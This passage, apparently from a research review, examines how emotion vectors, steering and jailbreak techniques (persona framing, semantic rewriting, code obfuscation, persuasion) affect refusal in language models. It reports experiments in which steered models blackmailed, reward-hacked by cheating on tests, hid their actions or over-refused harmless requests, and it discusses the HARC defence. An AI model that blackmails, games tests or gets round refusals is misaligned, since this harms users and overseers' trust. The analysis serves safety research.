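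The evidence that models represent arousal is weaker, which matters because arousal is central to the proposed explanations of the stress effect. The arousal correlation was no higher than 0.21 in either small model when Apertus wrote the stories, but roughly doubled in both when Gemma wrote them. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues about intensity. Hollowell obtained a correlation close to Anthropic's but did not count it as a replication, because it depended on the layer and the number of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. That could explain why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component that captured arousal, although they could recover it using human ratings.

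The best layer also differs between models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the valence correlation peaked before the middle of the network and then collapsed, while in Apertus-8B it stayed near zero for the first half and then rose sharply. A researcher who looked for an emotional shift at one fixed depth could miss it.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) also found a low-dimensional emotion space, which carried over to eight datasets in five languages. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) reproduced the detection of emotions that the text doesn't name and the response to changing quantities in Llama 3.1 8B, which the refusal experiments also used.

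The contrast between the user's message and the reply has much less support. In a related test on the base Gemma model, Hollowell found that none of twelve emotional scenarios produced its highest reading on the matching vector. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the matching emotion was among the top fifteen for all twelve scenarios, but Hollowell made that correction after seeing the test fail and does not count the result as a finding. The test also took readings at the end of the user's message, where they were less informative in Claude too. Anthropic's findings about individual tokens therefore have not been replicated in Gemma.

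### Emotion, vocabulary or situation?

A vector that is active on "I am furious" may be detecting anger or just the word "furious". Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, argues that most research on emotion in language models cannot distinguish the two, including research that uses Anthropic's stories. The criticism of those stories seems too harsh, since Anthropic's prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Hollowell checked 300 of the regenerated stories by hand and found no violations.

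Related vocabulary is harder to exclude. A story about fear may mention a pounding heart, and one about grief may mention a funeral. To estimate how much such words contribute, Hollowell rebuilt the emotion vectors from Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the network has processed any context. The valence correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.72 in the later layer, and the arousal correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.67. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already very close. So word meanings alone can produce much of the valence pattern, and a correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a model understands emotional situations.

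The dose test is better evidence, and so are experiments with stories that leave out emotional words. In earlier work that Keeman summarises, classifiers trained on the activations of six models perfectly separated 96 such stories from neutral ones. The classifiers were 1 to 7% less accurate at sorting these stories into eight emotions than at sorting text that named the emotion. Keeman's newer collection pairs each emotional scene with a neutral version. In one pair, a father looks at his daughter's college fund and finds that his brother has emptied it or, in the neutral version, that it has grown as expected. The characters, setting and length are nearly the same in both versions, but words such as "withdrawal" can still differ.

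A vector that tracks emotion can still give a misleading reading at a single token. Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents and found that 52.6% of the peaks fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". One of the passages with the highest readings for both "desperate" and "surprised" came from a patent for a combustion engine. The share was higher for random directions, at 66.0%, and the emotion vectors did pick out emotional passages when Hollowell looked at whole stretches of text. But Anthropic's comparison of the user and the reply relies on readings at individual tokens. The reading before the reply is probably not mere noise, because it correlates highly with the reply's emotion.

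A vector may also pick up information that the model hardly uses. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used human-written comments to extract eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. Readings along these directions were enough to classify tweets as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Removing the directions from the models' activations lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On film reviews the differences were smaller and not statistically significant after correction. An emotional prompt could likewise cause a clear shift along an emotion vector, but that shift might have little effect on whether the model refuses.

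*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with research on the brain and finds only partial support for calling these representations functional emotions. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the signatures in Claude are consistent. Human emotions also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations affect its output without a comparable reorganisation. These differences count against the analogy with human emotion, but the vectors could still affect refusal.

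*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises the objection most relevant to jailbreaks. It suggests that the model represents features of the situation, such as how constrained its options are, whether anyone is monitoring it, or whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so emotion vectors would pick up part of this representation even if emotion played no causal role. The dose test does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a larger dose is both more frightening and more dangerous.

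Peiris cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the "desperate" reading rose while the model struggled with an impossible proof and fell once it settled on a trivial workaround. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that the readings followed the change from being stuck to having a way forward. A defender of functional emotions could reply that people also feel relief when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem. Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors alongside other internal features in the same episodes, especially those where the model concealed what it was doing, to see whether the emotion vectors stay flat while concealment features are active.

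The same ambiguity applies to an urgency appeal. A deadline implies that there is little time and few alternatives, and the "desperate" reading could rise because the model represents those facts, without any emotional influence on the reply. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to compare prompts that state the same deadline with and without distress, and take readings just before the reply.

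## What steering along emotion directions does to refusal

A model's activations can record a user's distress without that information having any effect on refusal. Steering can test directly whether it does.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, ran an early version of this test on Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to provoke one of six emotions, and extracted emotion vectors from the model's activations on those scenarios. They gave the model 500 harmful instructions. It complied with none when unsteered, none with the sadness vector added, and all 500 with the happiness vector added.

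Zou and colleagues linked this to studies in which people comply more readily when they are in a good mood. But their results table has no random direction for comparison, and their examples suggest a simpler explanation. When happiness was added, the model opened its reply to a violent request by saying it was thrilled to help. Another emotion-steered reply opened with an apology. An enthusiastic opening more or less commits the model to answering, so the vector may have changed the tone of the reply, which then led to compliance. LLaMA-2 is also an old model, and later results contradict the simple rule that pleasant emotions raise compliance.

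### Two axes from 27 emotions

The most thorough steering study of refusal is by Sun and colleagues, who looked for one valence axis and one arousal axis underlying all the emotions instead of steering with single emotions. They started from their 27 emotion vectors, which they had built using only the texts with exactly one emotion label in a collection of 211,225. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. For example, Llama 3.1-8B rated anger −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

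The next step connects the ratings to the vectors. Principal component analysis gives each emotion a short list of coordinates z₁, z₂, … along the main directions u₁, u₂, … in which the 27 vectors differ. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

predicted arousal = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

The same weights define a direction in the model's activation space:

w = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + …

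If the weights were 3 and 4, for instance, the axis would be (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. An emotion at (2, 1) would have a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so the fit depends less on noise. They also adjusted the two axes to be perpendicular.

The fitted axes reproduced Llama's own ratings of 27 emotions with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a regression with enough components can match almost any 27 numbers. The steering experiments separately test whether the axes affect the model's behavior.

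Sun and colleagues fitted the axes separately at each layer and added the vector at every layer and token position. Fitting each layer separately seems wise, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the direction most closely matching human valence ratings changed considerably between layers in their two models.

### Effects on refusal and sycophancy

Steering Llama 3.1-8B along the arousal axis lowered its refusal rate on the harmful requests in HarmBench. The rate fell from 86.5% to 82.5% at α = +0.10, to 59.5% at α = +0.30, and to about 5% at α = +0.45, the largest steering strength.

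The 5% figure is a poor guide to what the model would reveal. At that strength, between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering were degenerate text, and a refusal classifier may well count gibberish as compliance. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of outputs were degenerate. The fall to 59.5% is a better estimate, and still a substantial effect, but it may include some degenerate outputs too, as Sun and colleagues give no degeneracy figure for 0.30. They also measured refusal rather than attack success, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be vague, wrong or harmless.

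*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even vectors unrelated to emotion, such as one for shorter answers, can raise attack success, so it is essential to test random directions as well. In Llama, nine random directions left refusal within two or three points of the baseline at every strength, which means that the effect of steering along the arousal axis depends on something particular to that axis.

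All nine controls had flat effects, which is puzzling because three of them were random directions inside the valence–arousal plane. Directions in that plane mix the two axes, so most of them should change refusal noticeably if both axes do. Sun and colleagues don't explain why these three didn't.

Steering in the opposite direction made Llama refuse more, including when the request was harmless. OKTest and XSTest measure this over-refusal. At α = −0.45, refusal rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest, although many outputs at that strength were again degenerate. The arousal axis therefore seems to affect refusal in general, rather than how the model responds to harmful content.

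Valence had less consistent effects. On XSTest, a push of −0.3 towards unpleasantness raised refusal from 8% to 55%, and an equal push towards pleasantness lowered it to 2%. The pattern was less clear on the other two sets.

The effect was weaker in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B refused 89.5% of HarmBench requests without steering, 87.0% at α = +0.45, 79.5% at +1.00 and 67.0% at +3.00. Steering ten times as strong as the moderate setting in Llama therefore reduced refusals by slightly less. Almost none of Qwen3-14B's outputs were degenerate, which makes this the easiest of the three results to interpret. Qwen3-8B also fell to 67.0% at +3.00, but 17% of its outputs were then degenerate, and its refusal rate hardly changed between −1.00 and +1.00.

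The difference in strength doesn't necessarily mean that refusal in Qwen depends less on emotion, because the same α can have a much larger effect in one model than in another. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports steering nine small models at similar nominal strengths. The resulting changes in the target emotion reading ranged from 16 in one version of Llama 3.2 to 7,591 in one version of Gemma 3, mostly because activations in some models cluster around a few dominant directions.

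Arousal steering also affected sycophancy, which Sun and colleagues measured as the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model's answer matched an opinion the user had stated. On questions about political types, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 84% at α = +0.30 and 61% at −0.30. On questions about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 84% at −0.30. On philosophy questions, it stayed between 65% and 71%. Sun and colleagues conclude that higher arousal makes the model more compliant in general, both in answering harmful requests and in agreeing with opinions.

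### Is it really arousal?

If that conclusion is right, an urgent or alarming prompt might weaken refusal by raising arousal. But the axis gets its name from how Sun and colleagues fitted it, and several of their results suggest that it measures something other than what psychologists call arousal.

Sun and colleagues compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. At the best layer, the valence axis correlated with human valence at 0.71, but the arousal axis correlated with human arousal at only 0.23. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 50% for valence and 5% for arousal. They point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This is a fair defence, but the arousal label still has little independent support.

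The 27 emotions are also a poor sample for measuring arousal. Llama rated 24 of them above zero, relief at zero, and only disappointment and sadness below. None of the labels means calm or content. Sadness and disappointment therefore mostly define the low end of the axis, and steering a model in that direction may make it seem more dejected than relaxed.

Steering made Llama's writing more intense. On prompts with no emotional content, steering towards high arousal raised the arousal of the text by 0.50 on a five-point scale, according to an automatic rater, while steering towards pleasantness raised it by 0.49 and towards unpleasantness by 0.22. But on XSTest, steering towards unpleasantness increased refusal and steering towards high arousal decreased it, so the intensity of the writing cannot be what determines whether Llama refuses.

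The results for single emotions fit the label even less well. Sun and colleagues steered Llama with six of the original emotion vectors on the same HarmBench requests, and all six raised refusal above the 86.5% baseline.

| Vector added | Valence rating | Arousal rating | Refusal at α = 0.10 | Refusal at α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
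| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 98.5% |

Steering with excitement and joy raised refusal. Excitement should have lowered it on both arousal and valence, because it has the highest arousal rating of all 27 emotions and one of the highest valence ratings. Joy should have lowered it too, as the happiness vector did in LLaMA-2. Sun and colleagues note the reversed sign and attribute the size of the effects to each emotion vector mixing valence with arousal, but that doesn't explain why refusal went up.

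A possible explanation lies in how they built the axes. Each emotion vector is a difference from neutral text, so it can be split into two parts:

v = c + d

where c is the average of all 27 emotion vectors and d is what distinguishes one emotion from the others. Sun and colleagues subtracted c before looking for the axes, which therefore describe only differences between emotions. Steering with a single emotion vector adds both parts. If c strongly increases refusal, every emotion vector could do so as well, even when its d has the opposite effect.

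The order of the results fits this explanation fairly well. Sadness and disgust have the two lowest arousal ratings of the six and produced the most refusal at α = 0.30, while fear and excitement produced the least. So the axis may correctly predict that excitement increases refusal less than sadness does, even though emotional content in general increases it. Steering with c alone would test this. The effect of c would also matter for prompts, because a frightened message differs from a neutral one both in being emotional and in expressing fear specifically.

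### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues attribute the axes' effect on refusal to what they call lexical mediation. Refusals and compliant answers tend to open with different words. In Llama, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and no compliant answers, while "Here" and "Yes" were typical of compliance. Sun and colleagues identified 21 such signature tokens.

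To choose the next token, a model gives each candidate a score, or logit. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the logit is the dot product of the residual stream h with an output vector u that belongs to the token:

logit = h · u

Adding αw to the residual stream changes the logit by α(w · u). If compliant openings lie further along w than refusing ones, steering in that direction will favour compliant openings whatever the request is about. Refusal would then change because "can't" and "sorry" are subdued, negative words, even if steering didn't create a state like excitement that changes how the model judges the request.

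The probabilities of the opening tokens moved as this account predicts.

| Push along the arousal axis | Total probability of refusal tokens | Requests where a refusal token was the likeliest opening | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 94% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 88% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 68% | 59.5% |

But almost anything that reduces refusal would produce a similar table, because most of Llama's refusals consist of these words. If steering changed an earlier judgement about whether to help, the opening words would change too, so the table can't show whether the judgement or the words changed first.

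Sun and colleagues therefore intervened directly on the 21 signature tokens. They recorded the tokens' logits at the first position of the answer and clamped them to those values at every later position. Without any steering, this cut refusal from 86.5% to 26.0%. Clamping the logits of 21 random tokens had no effect.

The result shows that Llama can't produce a normal refusal unless the logits of these tokens change during the answer. But the random tokens are a weak control. A token such as "I" has a very high logit at the start of a refusal, so clamping it keeps the word unusually likely throughout the answer, which could disrupt almost any sentence. Most random tokens have low logits, and keeping them low changes little. A stricter control would clamp tokens that were equally likely at the start but had nothing to do with refusal.

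The evidence that steering works through these tokens is weaker. With a push of α = −0.10, refusal was 90.0% without clamping and 44.0% with it. Sun and colleagues say that the steering effect collapses under clamping, but their figures show the reverse:

effect of steering without clamping: 90.0 − 86.5 = 3.5 points

effect of steering with clamping: 44.0 − 26.0 = 18 points

Clamping lowered the refusal rate overall, but steering made more difference with clamping than without it. One likely reason is that the clamped values came from the steered model's first position and so already contained the effect of steering. A test of mediation would steer the model while holding the signature tokens at their unsteered values. It would also need to steer towards high arousal, because that is the direction that weakens refusal, and the published clamping results cover only steering towards low arousal.

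The output vectors don't fit the account very well either. On average, the refusal tokens sit at −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while the compliance tokens sit at +0.012 and about zero. By these figures, the two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, although arousal controlled refusal more cleanly. Sun and colleagues report an angle of 256° for the difference on the valence–arousal circle, which would make it almost entirely arousal, but their averages imply about 197°, which is mostly valence.

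The direct effect also looks too small to explain the change in refusal. A push of 0.30 along an axis of length 1 changes the difference between the two groups of logits by roughly 0.30 × 0.007, or 0.002. Even if the pushes at all 32 layers added up fully, the total would be about 0.07, while the measured change in the log-odds of a refusal token was 5.63. The final rescaling step makes this calculation rough, but that step would have to magnify the push about eighty times to account for the measured change. Most of the effect probably comes from what later layers do with the altered activations.

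Sun and colleagues looked for such intermediate steps. They identified neurons whose output promotes refusal tokens and found that these neurons tend to point towards low arousal. Switching off the top 50 reduced refusal by about 2%, and switching off the top 500 reduced it by about 5%, while switching off random neurons changed it by half a percent in either direction. These neurons therefore contribute to refusal, but only slightly. Sun and colleagues note that steering may also affect planning or attention in ways they did not measure.

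The arousal axis is also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and the angle between the refusal direction and the valence–arousal plane is 86.5°. Subtracting the refusal direction from Llama's activations at a strength of 0.30 lowered the refusal rate to 2.0%, compared with 59.5% when steering along arousal at the same strength. So the arousal axis and the refusal direction aren't the same, though the arousal axis could still influence the refusal direction in later layers.

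### Effects without a change in wording

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) gives direct evidence, from an experiment on preferences, that emotional steering can work without altering the words. Berg and Kaiser had seven open-weight models write short passages about two meaningless places with names such as "Zone K7". They built a valence vector from passages expressing four pleasant and four unpleasant states and added it while the model processed the turns about one zone. They then switched it off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

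Steering made the passages about a zone more positive, so a model could prefer that zone just because its description was nicer. In the most informative version of their experiment, Berg and Kaiser therefore generated all the text without steering, then ran it through the model again, adding the vector only at tokens belonging to one zone. The text was identical in all conditions and steering was off when the model chose, so the conditions differed only in the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens.

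The models still tended to choose the zone processed under positive steering and avoid the one processed under negative steering, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The finding held robustly in five of the seven models, including Llama 3.1-8B, the main model in the refusal experiments.

Direct lexical mediation cannot explain this, because no vector was being applied when the model chose. The stored valence must have affected how later layers processed the question. Berg and Kaiser also found that the models' predictions about another person, who had never visited either zone, shifted just as much. The steering seems to have marked the zone itself as good or bad, rather than recording that the model had felt good or bad there.

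Steering a model toward pleasant emotions might, in the same way, make it more inclined to comply with a harmful request. But choosing between two arbitrary labels is very different from refusing a dangerous request, and refusal training may override a mild preference. In the OLMo-2 family, the effect of valence on choice was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during preference training, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The effect therefore seems to depend on training, which is a reason to expect steering to affect refusal differently across models too.

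### Desperation and calm in Claude

The most dramatic effects of emotion steering come from Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none tested refusal of harmful requests. Sofroniew and colleagues studied actions the model might take on its own initiative during a task.

One was the blackmail scenario with the email assistant, in which the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero. These figures describe an early, unreleased version of the model, and Sofroniew and colleagues note that the released version rarely behaves this way. They used the early version because the final one showed too much awareness of being in a test.

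The particular emotion seems to matter more here than its valence or arousal. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence doesn't explain the results. The "desperate" and "calm" results fit the idea that arousal makes models less safe, but the "nervous" result doesn't. Subtracting "nervous" ought to lower arousal, yet it increased blackmail, and the model then voiced few moral doubts about it. Nervousness and desperation are both agitated, unhappy states, but nervousness makes people hesitate, while desperation leads them to take risks.

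Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or engage in reward hacking, which here means passing the tests by cheating. As the strength of steering with "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. With "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. One task required an impossibly fast way to add up a list. The model cheated on it 30% of the time without steering, always when steered towards desperation at a strength of 0.05, and never when steered away from it.

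When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the model's reasoning filled with capital letters and outbursts. When they added "desperate", the model could cheat just as often while its reasoning read as composed and methodical. As in the zone experiment, the "desperate" vector changed a decision without making the wording emotional. A calm-sounding reply to an emotional appeal therefore doesn't prove that the appeal left the model's internal state unchanged.

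Much smaller models may respond differently. *Under Pressure* (2026) is a pilot with four two-choice questions. Its "pressure" vector raised the probability of taking a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in one with 0.8 billion. A "calm" vector had the opposite effect in each. Four questions are far too few to establish that the effect reverses between models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a vector with the same name has the same effect in every model.

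*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) also supports this caution. It compared two small models with opposite tendencies to comply and found that their emotion vectors had nearly the same arrangement, with a correlation of 0.81. The difference in compliance must come from something other than this arrangement, perhaps from how later processing uses the emotional information.

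The sycophancy results for Claude and Llama differ. Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, Claude normally disagreed politely with a user who believed their paintings predicted the future, but it encouraged the belief when "loving" was added. In Llama, Sun and colleagues found that lower arousal reduced sycophancy, which suggests that "calm" would reduce it too. But the tests differed, with Claude writing free replies to implausible statements and Llama answering multiple-choice questions. The low end of Llama's arousal axis may also have little to do with calm, because no calm emotions were used to construct it.

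During Claude's training tasks, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests, such as one for features designed to addict children. This fits the finding that adding an anger vector increases refusal in Llama, and it suggests that an agitated state can accompany refusal as well as undermine it. But this is only a correlation, and the vector's activity may just reflect the wording of the refusal.

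The other observation comes from Claude's choices between pairs of activities, some of them unsafe. Sofroniew and colleagues scored the activities with Elo ratings, where a larger gap means a stronger preference for the higher-rated activity. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, a 212-point rise would turn an even choice into a preference of about 77% to 23%. But without steering, helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583 and formatting data into tables 1,374, so the model would choose the fraud about 1% of the time. An extra 212 points would raise that to only about 3%. Emotional steering could therefore tip a close decision but barely change a firm one.

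The effect also depends on steering strength. Adding the "angry" direction increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell because the model exposed the secret to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that behaviour did not change steadily in one direction as emotion varied, and that some emotions made models safer. A result at one steering strength is therefore weak evidence of what a smaller or larger shift along the same direction would do.

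## How models represent refusal and harm, and other ways a prompt can get past them

An emotional appeal could weaken refusal without creating any emotion-like state. It might give the model a reason to help with something it still represents as harmful, make a harmful request seem harmless, or shift the model away from its usual assistant role. Each of these would affect the model's activations differently.

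### The refusal direction

Research on how models represent refusal starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between models' mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the resulting direction from the activations largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal needs this direction. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, which suggests that it is also enough to produce refusal.

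*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that a model should decline because it lacks the information to answer with closely matched prompts that it should decline for safety. For example, a pair might ask for the phone number of an invented person and of a real one. The refusal directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models at the layer where they agreed most (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The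 refusal direction therefore seems to represent a general tendency to decline, while the reason for declining seems to be partly represented elsewhere. If an emotion vector weakens refusal by acting on this shared part, it should also make a model less likely to decline questions it lacks the information to answer. Researchers could test that without any harmful requests.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

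Models usually refuse harmful instructions and answer harmless ones, so comparing the two sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated these properties by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay close to other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they lay close to other requests that the model answered. The harmfulness direction comes from the earlier position and the refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, an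 angle of roughly 84°.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to show that the two do different things. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction triggers a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

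The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, since steering with it produced an agreeable word, the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because that direction promotes words like "No", so "No" could have appeared whether or not the model's judgement had changed. When a reader raised a similar point under their post on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline.

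### What different jailbreaks change

Because there are two directions, a jailbreak can succeed in more than one way. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using successful examples of three attacks. Persona framing tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Semantic rewriting uses another model to rephrase the request until the target model answers. Code obfuscation hides the request inside a programming task.

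| Prompt | Harmfulness reading at the end of the request | Refusal reading at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, asked plainly | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low |
| Semantic rewriting | Low | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The row for semantic rewriting is odd because these prompts had a high refusal reading, yet all of them succeeded. Chua and colleagues say that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but this holds for only two of their three attacks. Either measuring at only one late layer misses something, or the refusal direction has less influence on whether a model refuses than the original experiments suggested.

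Chua and colleagues then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answers to derive a second pair of directions, for harmfulness and refusal, and measured the jailbroken answers along them. The harmfulness reading rose again once the model began to answer. Answers obtained through persona framing and rewriting had readings similar to those of other harmful answers, while those obtained through code obfuscation had weaker readings that still differed from those of harmless answers. The refusal reading also rose, but apparently too late to stop the answer. So a model can fail to represent the harm in a request, which may sound innocent after rewriting, and still represent the harmful content of its own answer.

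None of these attacks is an emotional appeal. The nearest evidence comes from a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness representation. It classified 75% of persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. In most of these cases, Qwen2 apparently still represented the prompt as harmful even though it answered. But many persuasion techniques aren't emotional, and the 75% figure doesn't separate them from those that are.

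Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using a larger set of attacks. Across 26 types of jailbreak and seven models, successful attacks, including those that rely on role-play, usually lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the request. They also computed a vector for each type by subtracting activations on plain requests from activations on the same requests with the jailbreak attached. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran usually defeated the other types too. In Vicuna 13B, an older chat model, between 0% and 13% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 66% after subtracting a random vector.

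To test how much the effect depended on harm recognition, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. The average share of attacks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B, but only from 5% to 7% in MPT 7B. Suppressing harm recognition seems to be a large part of how these jailbreaks work in some models and a small part in others. The amount of suppression also didn't predict which jailbreaks succeeded most often.

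The disagreement about role-play may come from the teams measuring different layers. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B and separate only in the late ones. They compared attacks at layer 27 of 32, while Ball and colleagues used middle layers, where a fall in refusal could also register as a fall in harmfulness. The teams also studied different models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

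Ball and colleagues included a happiness vector as a control, built with the method that Zou and colleagues had used to make LLaMA-2 comply with every harmful request. The happiness vector was much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to one another. This counts against the idea that jailbreaks in general make a model "happy", but the jailbreaks in the comparison relied on techniques such as role-play, formatting demands and meaningless suffixes. A vector computed from flattering or pleading prompts might have been more similar to the happiness vector.

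### Excuse, disguise or mood

These measurements suggest three ways an emotional appeal might succeed. It might give the model a reason to help despite the harm, such as an emergency. It might make the request look harmless, for example by making it seem to come from a worried parent who wants protective information. Or it might put the model into an affect-like state that weakens refusal whatever the request is about.

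| How the appeal works | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Stays high | Falls | The same reason, stated calmly, works about as well |
| Disguise | Falls | Usually falls too | Spelling out the harmful purpose restores refusal |
| Mood | Stays high | Falls | Unrelated emotional text also works, and undoing the emotional shift restores refusal |

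The harmfulness and refusal directions can show whether a prompt worked by disguising the harm, but not whether it worked by giving the model a reason to comply or by inducing something like a mood. If a tearful request leaves the harmfulness reading high and lowers the refusal reading, either of the last two could be the cause, so the 75% detection rate for persuasion prompts is compatible with both. Separating them requires emotional content unrelated to the request, as in Kuznetsov and colleagues' background stories. The small effect of those stories is compatible with a mood, though probably a weak one.

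The categories can also overlap. A pleasant state might make an ambiguous request seem more innocent. Mood would then act as a disguise and lower the harmfulness reading. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, so an appeal could hide one kind of harm but not another.

### Training harm recognition to trigger refusal

If persona framing works because a model recognises harm without refusing, tying the two together should help. HARC is a method for doing this by fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. For a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty

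L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5 and a prompt had readings of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4, so training would push up the refusal reading alone. Harmless prompts incur a penalty when either reading is positive. HARC applies the same rule to the early part of the answer, to catch requests whose harm becomes apparent only there. It also trains the model to write explicit refusals, with a further term that keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

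Chua and colleagues tested the result on persuasive rewrites made with Zeng and colleagues' method and on three other attacks. They also trained ordinary fine-tuned versions on the same data.

| Model and attack | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, persuasion | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
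| Qwen2.5-7B, code obfuscation | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Persuasion almost stopped working after HARC. In Llama, however, ordinary fine-tuning reduced its success nearly as much without any coupling, so the drop is little evidence of why persuasion had worked. HARC's clearer advantage in Llama was less over-refusal. The model originally refused 10.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% after HARC. In Qwen, coupling added more protection against persuasion than it did in Llama.

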